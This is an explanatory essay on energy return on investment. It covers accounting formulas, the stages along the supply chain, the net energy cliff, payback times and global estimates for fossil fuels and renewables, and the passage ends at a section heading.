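# Whole-economy energy return and the energy surplus available for growth

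## What energy return means for a whole economy

An economy needs energy to get energy. Drilling rigs burn diesel, refineries burn gas, and smelting the aluminium for a solar panel's frame uses energy before the panel produces any. Energy return on investment (EROI, or energy return) is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy spent, directly and indirectly, to deliver it. A well that yields 20 joules for every joule spent on it has an energy return of 20, often written 20:1. The societal energy return is the same ratio for an economy's whole energy system.

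Most writers on the subject ask whether modern societies can keep up their way of life as oil fields decline or as wind and solar replace them. A newer question is whether the energy needed to produce energy would limit how fast machines could multiply in a fully automated economy, where AI systems and robots do all the work that people do now, including building more machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that a new factory today is of little use without workers to staff it. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could manufacture its own workers could put far more of its output into new capacity. Its maximum growth rate is the fastest steady growth it can sustain with given techniques if it reinvests everything that production does not use up. Binder calculates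 that rate from input-output tables, the official tables of what each industry buys from every other industry per unit of output. Energy is one of many inputs in those tables, and it may or may not be the scarce one.

The ecologist Charles Hall coined the term "energy return on investment" (EROI) in the 1970s. In *Will EROI be the Primary Determinant of Our Economic Future?*, Hall (2017) traces it to his studies of migrating fish, which like all organisms invest energy to obtain more. Hall, Cutler Cleveland, Robert Kaufmann and others extended it to oil and other fuels in the 1980s, according to *A Review of the Past and Current State of EROI Data*. The simpler idea of net energy, the energy produced minus the energy used to get it, is at least a century old.

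### What counts as energy spent

Direct inputs are the fuel and electricity that the energy sector itself uses, such as diesel for a pump. Indirect inputs are the energy embodied in the goods and equipment it buys. The embodied energy of a drilling rig is all the energy that went into making it, including power for the assembly plant, heat for the steel furnace and fuel for the trucks that carried the ore. The resource itself, such as oil in the ground or sunlight on a panel, does not count as an input.

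Indirect inputs are harder to measure. A common shortcut is to multiply the energy sector's spending on a type of equipment by the supplying industry's average energy use per unit of money. Norway and Cavalié (2026), in *What Do EROIs Measure?*, list this conversion among the main uncertainties in the data they use.

Their chief concern is with energy that a producer takes from its own output. Suppose a gas field extracts 100 units, burns 20 of them in its own compressors, sells 80, and buys equipment with 4 units of embodied energy. Three formulas are in use:

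- The internal formula counts the 20 units as both output and input, and gives 100/24, or about 4.2.
- The standard formula counts them only as input: 80/24, or about 3.3.
- The external formula treats them as a production loss and leaves them out altogether: 80/4, or 20.

So the same gas field can have a return of 3 or 20, depending on the formula, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Norway and Cavalié argue for the external formula. If a producer always burns a quarter of its output, its internal return can never exceed 4 and its standard return can never exceed 3, however little equipment it needs, while its external return keeps rising with every unit delivered. For American oil and gas production in 2007, they report a standard return of about 11 and an external return of 15 to 24, depending on the estimate of indirect inputs.

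### From the well to the wheel

The second big choice is where along the supply chain to measure. *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels* (Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three stages. Primary energy is energy as extracted, such as crude oil. Final energy is what users buy, such as petrol or electricity. Useful energy is the motion, heat or light that users get from it.

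Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a barrel of crude oil contains 100 units of energy and takes 5 units to extract. The energy return at the primary stage is 100 divided by 5, or 20. Refining and delivery use another 10 units, and losses along the way leave 90 units of fuel in the customer's tank, so the return at the final stage is 90 divided by 15, or 6. The engine turns a quarter of the fuel's energy into motion and loses the rest as heat. The wheels therefore receive 22.5 units, and the return at the useful stage is 22.5 divided by 15, or 1.5. In general, the useful-stage return equals the final-stage return multiplied by the efficiency of the device that uses the energy, in this case one quarter.

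Which of two energy sources has the higher return can depend on the stage at which it is measured. Delannoy, Auzanneau and colleagues give the example of cars in *Emerging consensus on net energy paves the way for improved integrated assessment*. Electricity may reach the car at a lower return than petrol but have a higher return at the wheels, because an electric motor wastes much less energy. If the electricity had a final-stage return of 4 and the motor an efficiency of 80 percent, its useful-stage return would be 3.2, about twice that of petrol.

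Specialists disagree about the stage at which to measure energy return. Hall (2025), in *Energy return on investment (EROI)*, holds that the measure is most properly used at the point where people capture energy from nature. Aramendia and colleagues answer that the useful stage matters because society values light, motion and heat. Each is right for some questions. Measuring at the wellhead is better for finding out whether oil is getting harder to extract, because it excludes the effects of refining and engines. Measuring further down the chain is better for comparing an oil-based economy with an electric one. Comparing a primary-stage figure for oil with a final-stage figure for solar power is a mistake, and Aramendia and colleagues say this mismatch has made renewables look worse than they are.

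### The net energy cliff

Net energy is what remains after subtracting the energy spent to obtain it. If a source produces a gross output *E* with an energy return *R*, the cost of obtaining it was *E*/*R*, and the remainder is *E* − *E*/*R*. As a fraction of gross output, net energy is therefore

1 − 1/*R*

| Energy return | Share spent on getting energy | Share left over | Gross output needed for 1 unit of net energy |
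|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 98% | 1.02 |
| 20 | 5% | 95% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 1.11 |
| 5 | 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 1.1 | 91% | 9% | 11 |

A fall in energy return from 50 to 10 reduces the energy left for society by 8 percent of gross energy, while a fall from 5 to 2 reduces it by 30 percent. The slope of the curve is 1/*R*², so each point of return lost matters more as the return gets lower. Going from 50 to 49 takes away 0.04 percentage points, going from 5 to 4 takes away 5, and going from 2 to 1 takes away everything that was left. This shape is called the net energy cliff, a term that Chevallerau (2017), in *Is there such a thing as a "net energy cliff"?*, credits to the energy analyst Euan Mearns.

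The curve known as the "net energy cliff" has no sharp edge. Hall puts the start of the trouble at a return of about 10, and Norway and Cavalié put it at 10 to 15. By the formula, though, an economy with a return of 10 still keeps nine-tenths of its energy, and the curve is steepest below about 5. Its shape doesn't show whether a society needs some minimum return to function, which is a separate and disputed claim.

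Hall infers an energy return of 2 to 3, at the bottom of the table, for England between 1300 and 1750, when getting energy (then food, fodder and firewood) took roughly a third to a half of all economic activity. But energy's share of economic activity need not match the share of energy used to get it. The same caution applies to the claim in the blog post *Net energy cliff* (2008) that at a return of 3, potentially every third person would be gathering energy in some fashion. This would follow only if energy producers used the same share of the economy's labour as of its energy.

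Accounting choices also matter most when returns are low. Hall recounts a long dispute over ethanol made from maize, in which one side found a return of at least 1.7 and the other a return below 1. They differed mainly over whether to give credit for the residue from distilling, which farmers can feed to animals. By the formula, a return of 1.7 leaves 41 percent of the output as a gain, and any return below 1 means a loss. At higher returns, large disagreements have less effect on the surplus. The two sets of figures for American oil and gas, 11 and 15 to 24, leave surpluses of 91 percent and 93 to 96 percent. Norway and Cavalié reply that returns for a whole society are much lower than returns for a single fuel, so a gap of this size could matter more there.

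For the gas field that burned its own gas, the formula gives a surplus of 76 percent from the internal return of 4.2 and 95 percent from the external return of 20. The first is a share of the 100 units extracted and the second a share of the 80 units sold, so both come to 76 units. The internal and external returns therefore work equally well for calculating a surplus, as long as each percentage is applied to the right total. The standard formula for energy return gives only 56 units, because it subtracts the 20 units burned from the output and then subtracts them again as an input.

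The formula also misleads when applied to a useful-stage return, because that ratio divides motion by fuel. The barrel of oil had a useful-stage return of 1.5, which in the formula implies that only a third of the energy is left over. But if the 15 units of input had gone into car engines instead, they would have produced only 3.75 units of motion. Measured in motion on both sides, the surplus is 22.5 minus 3.75, or 83 percent of the output, the same share that the final-stage return of 6 implies. A low useful-stage return mostly reflects inefficient engines, not an energy sector that uses up most of the economy's energy.

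An economy can keep running when the energy return of a single source falls very low. Delannoy and colleagues note that a system with a return below 1 can still be worth running when it supplies a form of energy that people particularly want, and they cite industrial food production. Some other source has to cover the loss, so such a system can never be a society's main energy supplier.

Even for a whole economy, only part of the energy left over is available for growth. Most of it is used to run and repair what already exists. Steelworks need power, and so do the plants that make their spare parts. Chevallerau describes a model by Adam Brandt of Stanford University with four sectors (energy, materials, food and labour) in which meeting one of these needs adds to the others. As energy gets harder to produce, the energy sector draws more materials and labour from the other sectors, and the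 share of every sector's output left for other purposes drops along the same cliff-like curve.

The net energy ratio is the fraction of energy output left for consumption and net investment after the whole economy, including sectors other than energy, has met its running and replacement needs. The reinvestable surplus is the part of output that can go into new productive capacity once those needs and consumption are covered. An economy can have a high energy return and a small reinvestable surplus if its people consume most of its output.

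### Why the ratio contains no time

Energy return is a ratio of two amounts of energy, so it does not measure how quickly a source recovers the energy put into it. Suppose two sources each have a lifetime return of 10, need all their input energy at the start, and then produce at a steady rate. If the first lasts 25 years, it recovers its input energy in a tenth of that time, or two and a half years. If the second lasts one year, it does so in about five weeks, and its owner can use the recovered energy to build a successor more than two years earlier.

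This interval is the energy payback time, which is how long an installation takes to deliver the energy needed to build it. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives the example of a panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, so its payback time is ten days. This figure does not depend on how long the panel lasts. Today's solar panels take about a year to pay back, and much of their material helps them survive decades outdoors. Binder argues that an economy doubling its panels every few months would do better with less durable panels.

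Sources can also have different returns but the same payback time. Greentech Media compares a source that returns 10 units of energy per unit invested over ten years with one that returns 20 over twenty. Both deliver one unit a year for each unit invested. In the same article, Michael Liebreich, the founder of the research firm BloombergNEF, argues that even a modest return can be useful if it arrives within days or weeks instead of years. He also calls the ratio "absolutely useless", saying that it is dimensionless and gives no information about the energy invested, which may have been very cheap. Mearns, who based the net energy cliff on this ratio, now prefers to talk about the rate at which net energy arrives.

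Forecasting growth requires both the energy return ratio, which measures how much energy is left over, and the payback time, which measures how soon the energy invested is recovered. A device that recovers the energy used to make it in five weeks and breaks after six has a short payback time but a return of only 1.2. An economy that relied on it would spend five-sixths of its energy replacing broken devices.

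Energy planners also need to know when a power plant uses its energy inputs. Kessides and Wade (2011), in *Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners*, separate the energy used to build a plant from the energy used to run it. Imagine two plants that each last 25 years and have an energy return of 10. If the first needs all its input for construction, it takes two and a half years to produce that much energy. If the second needs only a tenth of its input for construction and the rest in small amounts as it runs, it recovers its construction energy in about 100 days. Because both plants have a return of 10, that figure alone can't distinguish them. Kessides and Wade therefore also use the doubling time, which is how long a plant takes to accumulate enough energy to build another like it, after supplying its share of society's demand and allowing for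 construction delays.

People also confuse lifetime returns with annual ones. A lifetime return divides all the energy an installation will ever produce by all the energy ever put into it. An annual return divides one year's output, usually that of a whole industry or country, by the same year's inputs. King, Maxwell and Donovan (2015), in *Comparing World Economic and Net Energy Metrics, Part 1*, complain that writers use the same name for both, and prefer to call the annual version a power return ratio, since power is energy per unit of time. Estimates for whole economies are usually annual because national statistics are compiled yearly.

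In an industry of constant size, the lifetime and annual returns are equal. For example, 100 solar panels that each take 10 units of energy to make and yield 4 units a year for 25 years have a lifetime return of 10. They produce 400 units a year, and replacing the four panels that wear out each year takes 40 units, so the annual return is also 10. If the owner builds 20 panels in a year instead of four, construction uses 200 units and the annual return drops to 2, although each panel's lifetime return is still 10. Delannoy and colleagues expect a similar temporary dip in the real energy system during a rapid build-out of renewables. If the owner builds 40 panels, the annual return is 1, and the panels' entire output goes into making more panels.

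## Global estimates at the primary, final and useful stages

Worldwide, coal, oil and gas together return about 30 units of energy for each unit spent when calculated at the primary stage, 6 to 8.5 at the final stage and about 3.5 at the useful stage. These are annual returns, and they differ mostly because of the stage at which they are calculated.

### From the wellhead to the customer

*Estimation of global final-stage energy-return-on-investment for fossil fuels* (Brockway, Owen and Brand-Correa, 2019) calculates the energy return of the world's fossil fuels from 1995 to 2011, both as the fuels left the ground and as users bought them. It takes energy output and direct inputs from the world energy balances of the International Energy Agency (IEA). The balances record how much fuel each country extracts, how much goes into refineries and power stations, how much the energy industry burns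 for its own use and how much reaches users.

The estimates of indirect inputs come from Exiobase, a multi-region input-output model. It links the input-output tables of many countries through trade, so researchers can trace the purchases behind a product across borders. If a Norwegian oil company buys a German pump made of Chinese steel, the model counts the energy used to make the steel as an input to Norwegian oil. Because the model uses industry averages, it treats efficient and wasteful steelworks in the same country alike.

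Brockway and colleagues found a return of about 30 at the primary stage, in line with earlier estimates, and about 6 at the final stage. The final-stage figure is an average of two products with very different returns. In *Energy Return On Investment*, a commentary on these results, Marco Raugei, an energy analyst at Oxford Brookes University, puts the returns at about 7.5 for refined fuels and 3 for electricity from fossil fuels.

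This example uses invented numbers, chosen to match these averages, to show how the energy return falls from 30 to 6. Suppose the world spends 10 units of energy to extract 300 units of fossil fuel. Of these, 195 go to refineries and processing plants, and 180 reach users as fuel. The other 105 go to power stations, which lose most of the energy as waste heat. The grid loses a little more, and users receive 36 units of electricity.

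| | Fuels | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy extracted | 195 | 105 | 300 |
| Energy delivered to users | 180 | 36 | 216 |
| Energy spent on extraction | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Energy spent on refining, power stations and delivery | 17.5 | 8.5 | 26 |
| Total energy spent | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Return at the primary stage | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Return at the final stage | 7.5 | 3 | 6 |

The 69 units lost between the coal mine and the socket reduce the output but do not count as energy spent, because they are part of the fuel that the power station converts. Energy spent after extraction includes heat for refineries, diesel for tankers, electricity for a power station's own pumps, and the energy embodied in what these businesses buy.

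Losses and extra inputs both lower the return, but the inputs lower it more. The return would be 21.6 (216 divided by 10) with only the losses, and 8.3 (300 divided by 36) with only the extra inputs. The real estimates have the same pattern. Raugei points out that refining and transport need more energy than extraction does.

Accounts differ on how fast the final-stage return fell. When the paper came out, its co-author Lina Brand-Correa said the return on finished fuels had dropped by roughly 23 percent over the 16 years (University of Leeds, *Fossil fuels offer a poor return on energy investment*, 2019). Raugei describes the same results as a slow decline at the primary stage and a much flatter trend at the final stage.

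The 23 percent figure most likely describes the primary stage, as Raugei says. If the primary return in the example had fallen by 23 percent, from 39 to 30, the energy used in extraction would have risen from 7.7 units to 10. The other 26 units would not have changed, so the final-stage return would have fallen by only about 6 percent, from 6.4 to 6. For the final-stage return to fall by 23 percent, the energy spent per unit delivered would have to rise by 30 percent, and extraction is too small a part of the total to easily explain that rise on its own.

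### From the customer to the useful stage

Aramendia and colleagues extended the final-stage estimate to the years 1971 to 2020, and then to the useful stage. They used the IEA balances to follow each fuel from extraction to sale and calculate how much final energy the industry uses for each unit it delivers. To find the indirect inputs, which are the energy used by the industry's suppliers, they compared energy use in the Exiobase world economy with that in a hypothetical one without a fossil fuel industry, then subtracted what the industry burns itself from the difference. Exiobase covered only 1995 to 2015, so for other years they assumed the average ratio of indirect inputs to output from that period.

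To estimate returns at the useful stage, Aramendia and colleagues multiplied each fuel's final-stage return by the average efficiency of the devices that use it. The efficiencies come from a separate database that lists, for each country, how much of each fuel goes into car engines, boilers, furnaces and other equipment, and how much motion, heat or light comes out. For all fossil fuels together, the return in 2020 was about 8.5 at the final stage and 3.5 at the useful stage.

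The table gives their useful-stage results by fuel. Its last column shows the final-stage return at which renewable electricity would provide as much net useful energy as each fuel.

| Fuel | Useful-stage return, 1971 | Useful-stage return, 2020 | Return renewable electricity would need, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fossil fuels | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Gas | 14.3 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| Coal | 5.3 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
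| Oil products | 1.96 | 2.04 | 3.1 |

The return for gas falls little between the final stage, where it was 10.7, and the useful stage, because much of the gas goes into boilers and furnaces that turn most of its energy into heat. Oil goes mainly into engines, which waste most of its energy. The useful-stage return of fossil fuels therefore varies widely by use. In 2020 it was 14.1 for low-temperature heating, such as warming rooms, and only 1.6 for road transport.

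Part of the gap between gas and oil may come from the statistics. The IEA does not report the energy used to process gas separately from the energy used to extract oil and gas, so Aramendia and colleagues split the total evenly between the two fuels. They think this may make oil look somewhat worse than it is and gas slightly better. The split does not affect the figure for oil and gas combined, which was 3.0 at the useful stage.

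Between 1971 and 2020 the average final-stage return fell from 9.6 to 8.5, while the useful-stage return rose from 2.9 to 3.5. Delivering fuel took more energy, but engines, heaters and other devices got better at using it. Gas is the exception, because gas heating was already too efficient for better boilers to make up for the fall in its final-stage return. That return was at least 14.3 in 1971, since the useful-stage return was 14.3 and a boiler can't give out more heat than the fuel contains. By 2020 it had fallen by at least a quarter, to 10.7.

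At the final stage, Aramendia and colleagues estimate a return of 8.5, compared with 6 for Brockway and colleagues. Part of the difference is probably due to Aramendia and colleagues leaving out the energy embodied in the industry's capital investment, such as new rigs, buildings and pipelines, because Exiobase does not show which industry makes each investment. They therefore call their returns an upper bound. The difference in net energy is modest, since a return of 6 leaves 83 percent of the output and a return of 8.5 leaves 88 percent. The two estimates are not independent, because both rely on the IEA balances and Exiobase, and Paul Brockway worked on both.

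A different treatment of the industry's own fuel would change the result more. Aramendia and colleagues use the previous section's internal formula, so fuel that a refinery produces and burns itself counts as both output and input. Direct energy use is two-thirds to four-fifths of all inputs, depending on the fuel. If the industry produces much of that energy itself, the external formula would give a return several times higher. The IEA balances don't separate self-produced energy from purchased energy, so they can't show how much higher.

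### The return that renewable electricity would need

Electric devices usually waste less energy than engines and boilers, so renewable electricity can match fossil fuels with a lower final-stage return. The car from the previous section shows how much lower. Petrol had a final-stage return of 6, and the engine turned a quarter of the petrol's energy into motion. Using one unit of petrol to produce more petrol therefore yielded 1.5 units of motion. Burning that unit in the car instead would have yielded 0.25 units, so the net gain was 1.25 units.

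Now take one unit of electricity spent on building wind turbines with a final-stage return of *R*. An electric motor with an efficiency of 80 percent turns their output into 0.8 × *R* units of motion. Used directly, the original unit would have given 0.8, so the net gain is 0.8 × (*R* − 1). This equals 1.25 when *R* is about 2.6. Electricity with a return of 2.6 is then as good for driving as petrol with a return of 6. In general, the return at which the two are equal is

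*R* = 1 + (*U* − *f*)/*e*

where *U* is the useful-stage return of the fossil fuel, *f* the efficiency of the device that burns it and *e* the efficiency of the electric device that replaces it.

Using actual data for 2020, Aramendia and colleagues get 2.4 for road transport and 4.6 for the average mix of fossil fuels. The figure is higher for low-temperature heating, at 14.3, because an electric heater has little or no advantage over a good gas boiler.

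They compared these thresholds with returns for solar and wind power from a 2022 review by David Murphy, Raugei and others. According to Clemson University's *Energy return on investment (EROI) harmonization*, the review aimed to make published estimates for the major energy technologies comparable at the point of use. The median return was 11.4 for solar panels and 23.6 for wind. Both are well above the average threshold of 4.6, as are the lowest values in the review, about 8 for solar and 12 for wind. However, the solar median is below the threshold of 14.3 for heating rooms.

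The threshold depends heavily on the type of heater. Aramendia and colleagues assumed that ordinary electric heaters would replace boilers, since heat pumps were still rare worldwide. A heat pump moves heat from outside into a building and can deliver several units of heat per unit of electricity. If heat pumps supplied heat up to 100°C, except for cooking, the average threshold would fall from 4.6 to 2.2. The lower figure does not include the energy needed to build the heat pumps.

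Solar and wind power also need storage, and sometimes produce more than anyone can use. To estimate the effect, Aramendia and colleagues took eight published scenarios for Europe and the United States, subtracted the unused electricity in each, and added the energy needed to make the storage. Their hardest case is a high-demand American scenario in which 14 percent of solar and wind output is wasted and about 25 percent passes through storage.

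If batteries do all the storing, the median solar panel's energy return falls from 11.4 to about 7.7. Of every 100 units generated, 61 go straight to users and 25 go into batteries, which deliver about 21, so users receive 82 units. At a return of 11.4, the panels took 8.8 units to make. By the estimate that Aramendia and colleagues use, batteries deliver 11 units over their lives for each unit used to make them, so supplying 21 units takes another 1.9. Dividing 82 by the total of 10.7 gives about 7.7, which is still above the average threshold of 4.6 but below the thresholds for coal and gas.

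The conclusion is less secure if batteries take much more energy to make. Aramendia and colleagues also cite Pulido and colleagues, who estimate that storage returns only 1.1 to 2.3 units of energy per unit invested. In the same calculation, these values would lower solar power's return to between 3 and 4.6, at best matching the average fossil mix. This result combines the worst scenario with the most pessimistic storage estimates, but it shows that the case for solar depends partly on the energy return of batteries, which researchers have not settled.

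The same efficiency advantage shortens the energy payback time. Using the returns in the review and assuming a 25-year life, Aramendia and colleagues calculate payback times of 0.7 to 3.1 years for solar and 0.9 to 1.9 years for wind. They then calculate how long an installation takes to replace the useful energy, rather than the fuel, that went into making it. Measured this way, the payback time is 23 percent shorter for an installation that displaces the average fossil mix.

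### Raugei's objection to mixed comparisons

Raugei's commentary followed his earlier piece, "Net energy analysis must not compare apples and oranges". He objects that many writers compare the energy return of crude oil or coal at the point of extraction with that of solar or wind electricity at the point of use. Coal at the mine still has to be converted to electricity in a power station, whereas a solar panel produces electricity from the start, so its returns at the two points are nearly the same.

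Comparing energy returns measured at different stages can reverse a conclusion. Setting 30 for fossil fuels against 11.4 for solar power suggests that a move to solar would cut the energy return by almost two-thirds. If both are measured as electricity, the fossil fuel figure is 3, and the same move would raise the return almost fourfold. Forecasts of scarcity depend heavily on such inputs. King and van den Bergh (2018), for instance, warned that current lifestyles might suffer without vast savings in energy use. They concluded that solar and wind power would have to grow two to three times faster than in other proposals to maintain present net energy returns.

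Correcting a primary-stage return only for the power station's efficiency still overstates the final-stage return. In the worked example, 34 percent of the fuel's energy reached users as electricity. Multiplying the primary-stage return of 30 by 0.34 gives about 10, more than three times the actual final-stage return of 3, because this calculation leaves out the energy used to run the power station and deliver its fuel and electricity.

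Brockway and colleagues gave the best reply to Raugei by estimating the final-stage figures he had found missing, and he welcomed their estimate as a correction to the record.

The figures support Raugei's claim that renewable electricity now typically has a higher return than fossil electricity ever had. But this comparison covers only electricity. People use much of the world's fossil energy as fuel, which has a final-stage return of about 7.5, and replacing a gas boiler is harder than replacing a coal-fired power station. Raugei himself calls for studies of whole energy systems that include fuels, electricity, grids and storage.

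Estimates measured at the same stage can still differ in other ways. *Comparing Apples to Apples* argues for a common life-cycle method, which adds up the inputs over a product's whole life. Aramendia and colleagues could not follow it fully because their fossil returns are annual, while the solar and wind returns they took from the review are lifetime figures. They also note that life-cycle studies tend to miss some suppliers. In one comparison they cite, a more complete method raised the energy inputs by 13 to 33 percent. That increase would lower the median solar return from 11.4 to between 8.6 and 10.1, still about twice the average threshold.

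### Two centuries of estimates from prices

Price records go back to the early coal mines, further than energy statistics of the kind the IEA compiles. *Long-term estimates of the energy-return-on-investment (EROI) of coal, oil, and gas* (Court and Fizaine, 2017) uses prices to estimate global primary-stage returns for coal from 1800, oil from 1860 and gas from 1890, all up to 2012. The idea is that a fuel which takes a lot of energy to produce should also cost a lot.

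They start with the price of a unit of fuel and divide it by the industry's gross margin to get the cost of production. They then multiply that cost by the amount of energy the world economy uses per dollar of output, which gives an estimate of the energy spent. The return is therefore

*R* = *m*/(*p* × *i*)

where *m* is one plus the profit rate, *p* the price per unit of energy and *i* the energy used per dollar. Suppose a fuel sells for $5,000 per terajoule (a million megajoules), the profit rate is 10 percent and the economy uses 10 megajoules per dollar. Then *p* × *i* is 50,000 megajoules per terajoule, or 0.05, and the return is 1.1 divided by 0.05, which is 22.

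By this method, the returns of oil and gas peaked in the 1930s and 1940s, at around 50 for oil and 150 for gas, and have declined since. At first, better techniques raised these returns faster than the depletion of easy deposits lowered them. Coal's return broadly rose over the whole two centuries and was around 80 in the last decade of the series.

These numbers are much rougher than the estimates from energy statistics, and Court and Fizaine ask readers to rely only on trends and orders of magnitude. Most of their prices come from the United States, and they treat them as world prices, which is a bold assumption for coal because it was expensive to ship. They also assume that the energy industry's spending uses as much energy per dollar as average spending, although the industry buys more steel and fewer services than the rest of the economy. If its spending really uses twice as much energy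 per dollar, every return should be half as high, but the curves would keep the same shape as long as that factor stayed constant over time.

Prices also move for reasons unrelated to the energy needed for production. If a cartel triples the price of oil while the energy needed to produce it stays the same, the formula cuts the estimated return by two-thirds unless the estimated profit rate rises to match. A glut that lowers the price raises the estimated return. The highest value for oil, 70, is for 1931, when the Depression and new Texan fields had pushed the price down, so it may reflect the low price as much as the geology.

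Court and Fizaine compared their oil and gas results for 1992 to 2006 with an earlier estimate by Gagnon and colleagues, and the comparison was fairly reassuring. Both series rose until 1999 and then fell, although Court and Fizaine's was about 20 percent higher on average and much more volatile.

### Estimates for whole energy systems

More recent studies cover entire energy systems rather than just fossil fuels, as Raugei had recommended. Dupont, Germain and Jeanmart estimate a worldwide return of 9.4 for 2018. *A system-wide Energy Return on Investment (EROI) approach to Australia's renewables transition* (Lloyd-Hurwitz, Khandoker and Reedman, 2025) assesses Australia's energy system as the country moves away from fossil fuels.

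*The Decline of Global Energy Return on Energy Invested (EROI)* uses national input-output tables to estimate returns for 76 countries and the world as a whole from 1995 to 2020. Most countries have low returns and a few with rich energy resources have very high ones, so a world average can hide large differences. The estimated global return fell by 1.6 percent a year, or about a third over the period. Aramendia and colleagues found that the return for fossil fuels at the final stage fell much less, by 11 percent in half a century. The 76-country study measures returns by what the energy sector spends, so price changes may account for part of the difference, as they do in Court and Fizaine's work.

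### Which disagreements are about the world

Estimates of 30 and 3.5 for the energy return of fossil fuels can both be consistent with the same data on mines, refineries and engines, because they measure energy at different stages. The first counts primary energy, as crude oil and coal, while the second counts useful energy, as motion and heat. Choosing between them therefore depends on the question being asked rather than on new data.

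Researchers also disagree about what to count as an input at a given stage. Both Brockway and colleagues and Aramendia and colleagues count the energy used to produce what the energy industry buys. Court and Fizaine's price method also includes the energy used to provide the industry's workers with food, housing and travel, because wages are part of the price. Researchers must also choose whether to count a refinery's own fuel as an input. *A key feedback loop* warns that such choices make the ratio easy to manipulate.

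By contrast, researchers could in principle measure the energy embodied in the fossil fuel industry's rigs and pipelines. Better investment data would show how far below 8.5 the true final-stage return lies. Surveys of battery factories could likewise show whether batteries return about 11 times the energy spent on making them, as Aramendia and colleagues assume, or far less, as the estimates by Pulido and colleagues imply. In the hardest scenario, the battery figure determines whether solar power has a clearly higher return than the average fossil mix. Court and Fizaine infer from the price of American anthracite, a high-quality coal, that coal's return is still rising, but records of the energy used by mines around the world would be a far better guide to whether it is.

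## How much energy goes into producing energy, and how much is left to reinvest

The world's energy sector uses roughly a tenth of the energy it produces. Most of the other nine-tenths keeps the rest of the economy running or goes to consumers, and only a few percent goes into expanding the economy.

Dupont, Germain and Jeanmart, in *Estimate of the societal Energy Return on Investment (EROI)*, calculate these shares for 2018 with a model that divides the world economy into an energy sector and a sector for everything else. The second sector makes a single good that people can consume, businesses can use up as materials and parts, and both sectors can install as equipment. Each sector needs energy, materials and equipment in fixed proportion to its output.

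### What the energy sector uses

The energy data come from the IEA. In 2018, users worldwide consumed 416.1 exajoules of final energy (an exajoule, or EJ, is a billion billion joules). Dupont and colleagues add the 35.1 EJ that the energy industry itself used and the 9.3 EJ lost in power lines and pipelines. They subtract the 38.4 EJ of fuel that manufacturers turned into products such as plastics and asphalt, which gives a gross output of 422.1 EJ.

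The energy sector's direct inputs were 41.2 EJ, or 9.8 percent of gross output. They consist of losses and 31.9 EJ of the industry's own energy use. Dupont and colleagues assign the remaining 3.2 EJ of own use to the rest of the economy because it went into making the feedstock for plastics and similar products.

The indirect inputs are estimated from the model's parameters, which imply that the energy sector bought about $1.4 trillion of goods and services in 2018 and wore out about $0.7 trillion of equipment, in 2010 dollars. The rest of the economy used 1.7 megajoules of energy per dollar of output, so these goods, services and equipment took about 3.5 EJ to produce, or 0.8 percent of gross energy output. Total inputs were therefore 44.7 EJ, and the energy return was 422.1 divided by 44.7, or 9.4.

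About 92 percent of the inputs were direct energy, and only 2.5 percent was energy embodied in equipment. In the model, it takes $39 of equipment to produce a gigajoule (a thousand megajoules) a year. At 1.7 megajoules per dollar, that equipment embodies 67 megajoules, which it produces in about 25 days. So today's mostly fossil system recovers the energy in its equipment within weeks, but has to use a tenth of its output to keep running for as long as it operates. Solar panels and wind turbines, by contrast, need nearly all their energy inputs at the start and hardly any to run.

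Other ways of counting give somewhat different returns. If the energy sector's own use counts as an input but not as part of the output, the return is 8.5, compared with about 6 for fossil fuels alone in the estimate by Brockway and colleagues. The treatment of losses in power lines and pipelines makes more difference. Dupont and colleagues count these losses as an input because the sector has to produce that energy to deliver the rest. But they do not count the heat that power stations lose, and one could argue that losses in the wires should be treated the same way. If line and pipeline losses are not counted as an input, the return is 11.7.

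Dupont and colleagues also varied the parameters they had to estimate, such as the lifetime of equipment and the share of consumer spending that goes on energy. The return stayed between 8.7 and 10. It moved little because none of the tests changed the direct inputs, which come from the energy statistics. At the upper end, the energy sector buys no goods or services apart from equipment, which isn't realistic. The real uncertainty is larger than this range suggests, since the treatment of losses alone changes the result by more than any of the tests did.

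The estimate of indirect inputs is probably too low. Dupont and colleagues get 1.7 megajoules per dollar by dividing the energy used outside the energy sector by the total sales of businesses there. Total sales count the steel in a drilling rig twice, once when the steelworks sells it and again in the price of the rig. The figure therefore covers the energy the average business uses per dollar of its own sales, but not the energy its suppliers used. In the model, businesses spend 56 cents of every dollar of output on materials, services and replacement equipment. Adding the energy embodied in those raises the figure from 1.7 to 3.9 megajoules per dollar and lowers the energy return from 9.4 to about 8.6. The energy sector also buys more steel and cement than the average business. If its purchases took twice as much energy per dollar as average, the return would be about 7.4.

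Dupont and colleagues cite three studies to support their split between direct and indirect inputs. Two, by Dale and colleagues and by Brandt, assume that about 90 percent of inputs are direct, without measuring the share. The third, by Gagnon and colleagues, used American and British data and found that indirect inputs were 9 to 11 percent of the total for oil and gas. Aramendia and colleagues put the indirect share for fossil fuels higher, at a fifth to a third, which would lower the return from 9.4 to between 6.8 and 8.2. A return between 7 and 9 therefore seems more likely, although this hardly changes the surplus, which is 86 percent of gross output at a return of 7 and 89 percent at 9.4.

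The UN Statistics Division's *2025 Energy Statistics Pocketbook* (2025) gives a newer balance, for 2022. Final consumption was 426.0 EJ, the energy industry's own use 39.2 EJ, losses 10.0 EJ and non-energy uses 43.3 EJ. The same steps give direct inputs of 45.2 EJ out of a gross output of 431.9 EJ, or 10.5 percent. If indirect inputs had the same share as in 2018, the return would be 8.8. The UN compiles its balances separately from the IEA, so the difference between 9.8 and 10.5 percent is not evidence that the share of direct inputs rose. The UN reports that final consumption grew by only 1.6 percent in 2023, so the share is unlikely to have changed much since 2022.

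In the same balance, the energy industry's own use in 2022 included 12.5 EJ of natural gas, 10.4 EJ of oil products and 8.8 EJ of electricity. Electricity also accounted for 7.1 EJ of the 10 EJ of losses. Power stations and other plants lost a further 143 EJ converting one form of energy into another, over three times all the direct inputs.

### The energy sector's share of GDP

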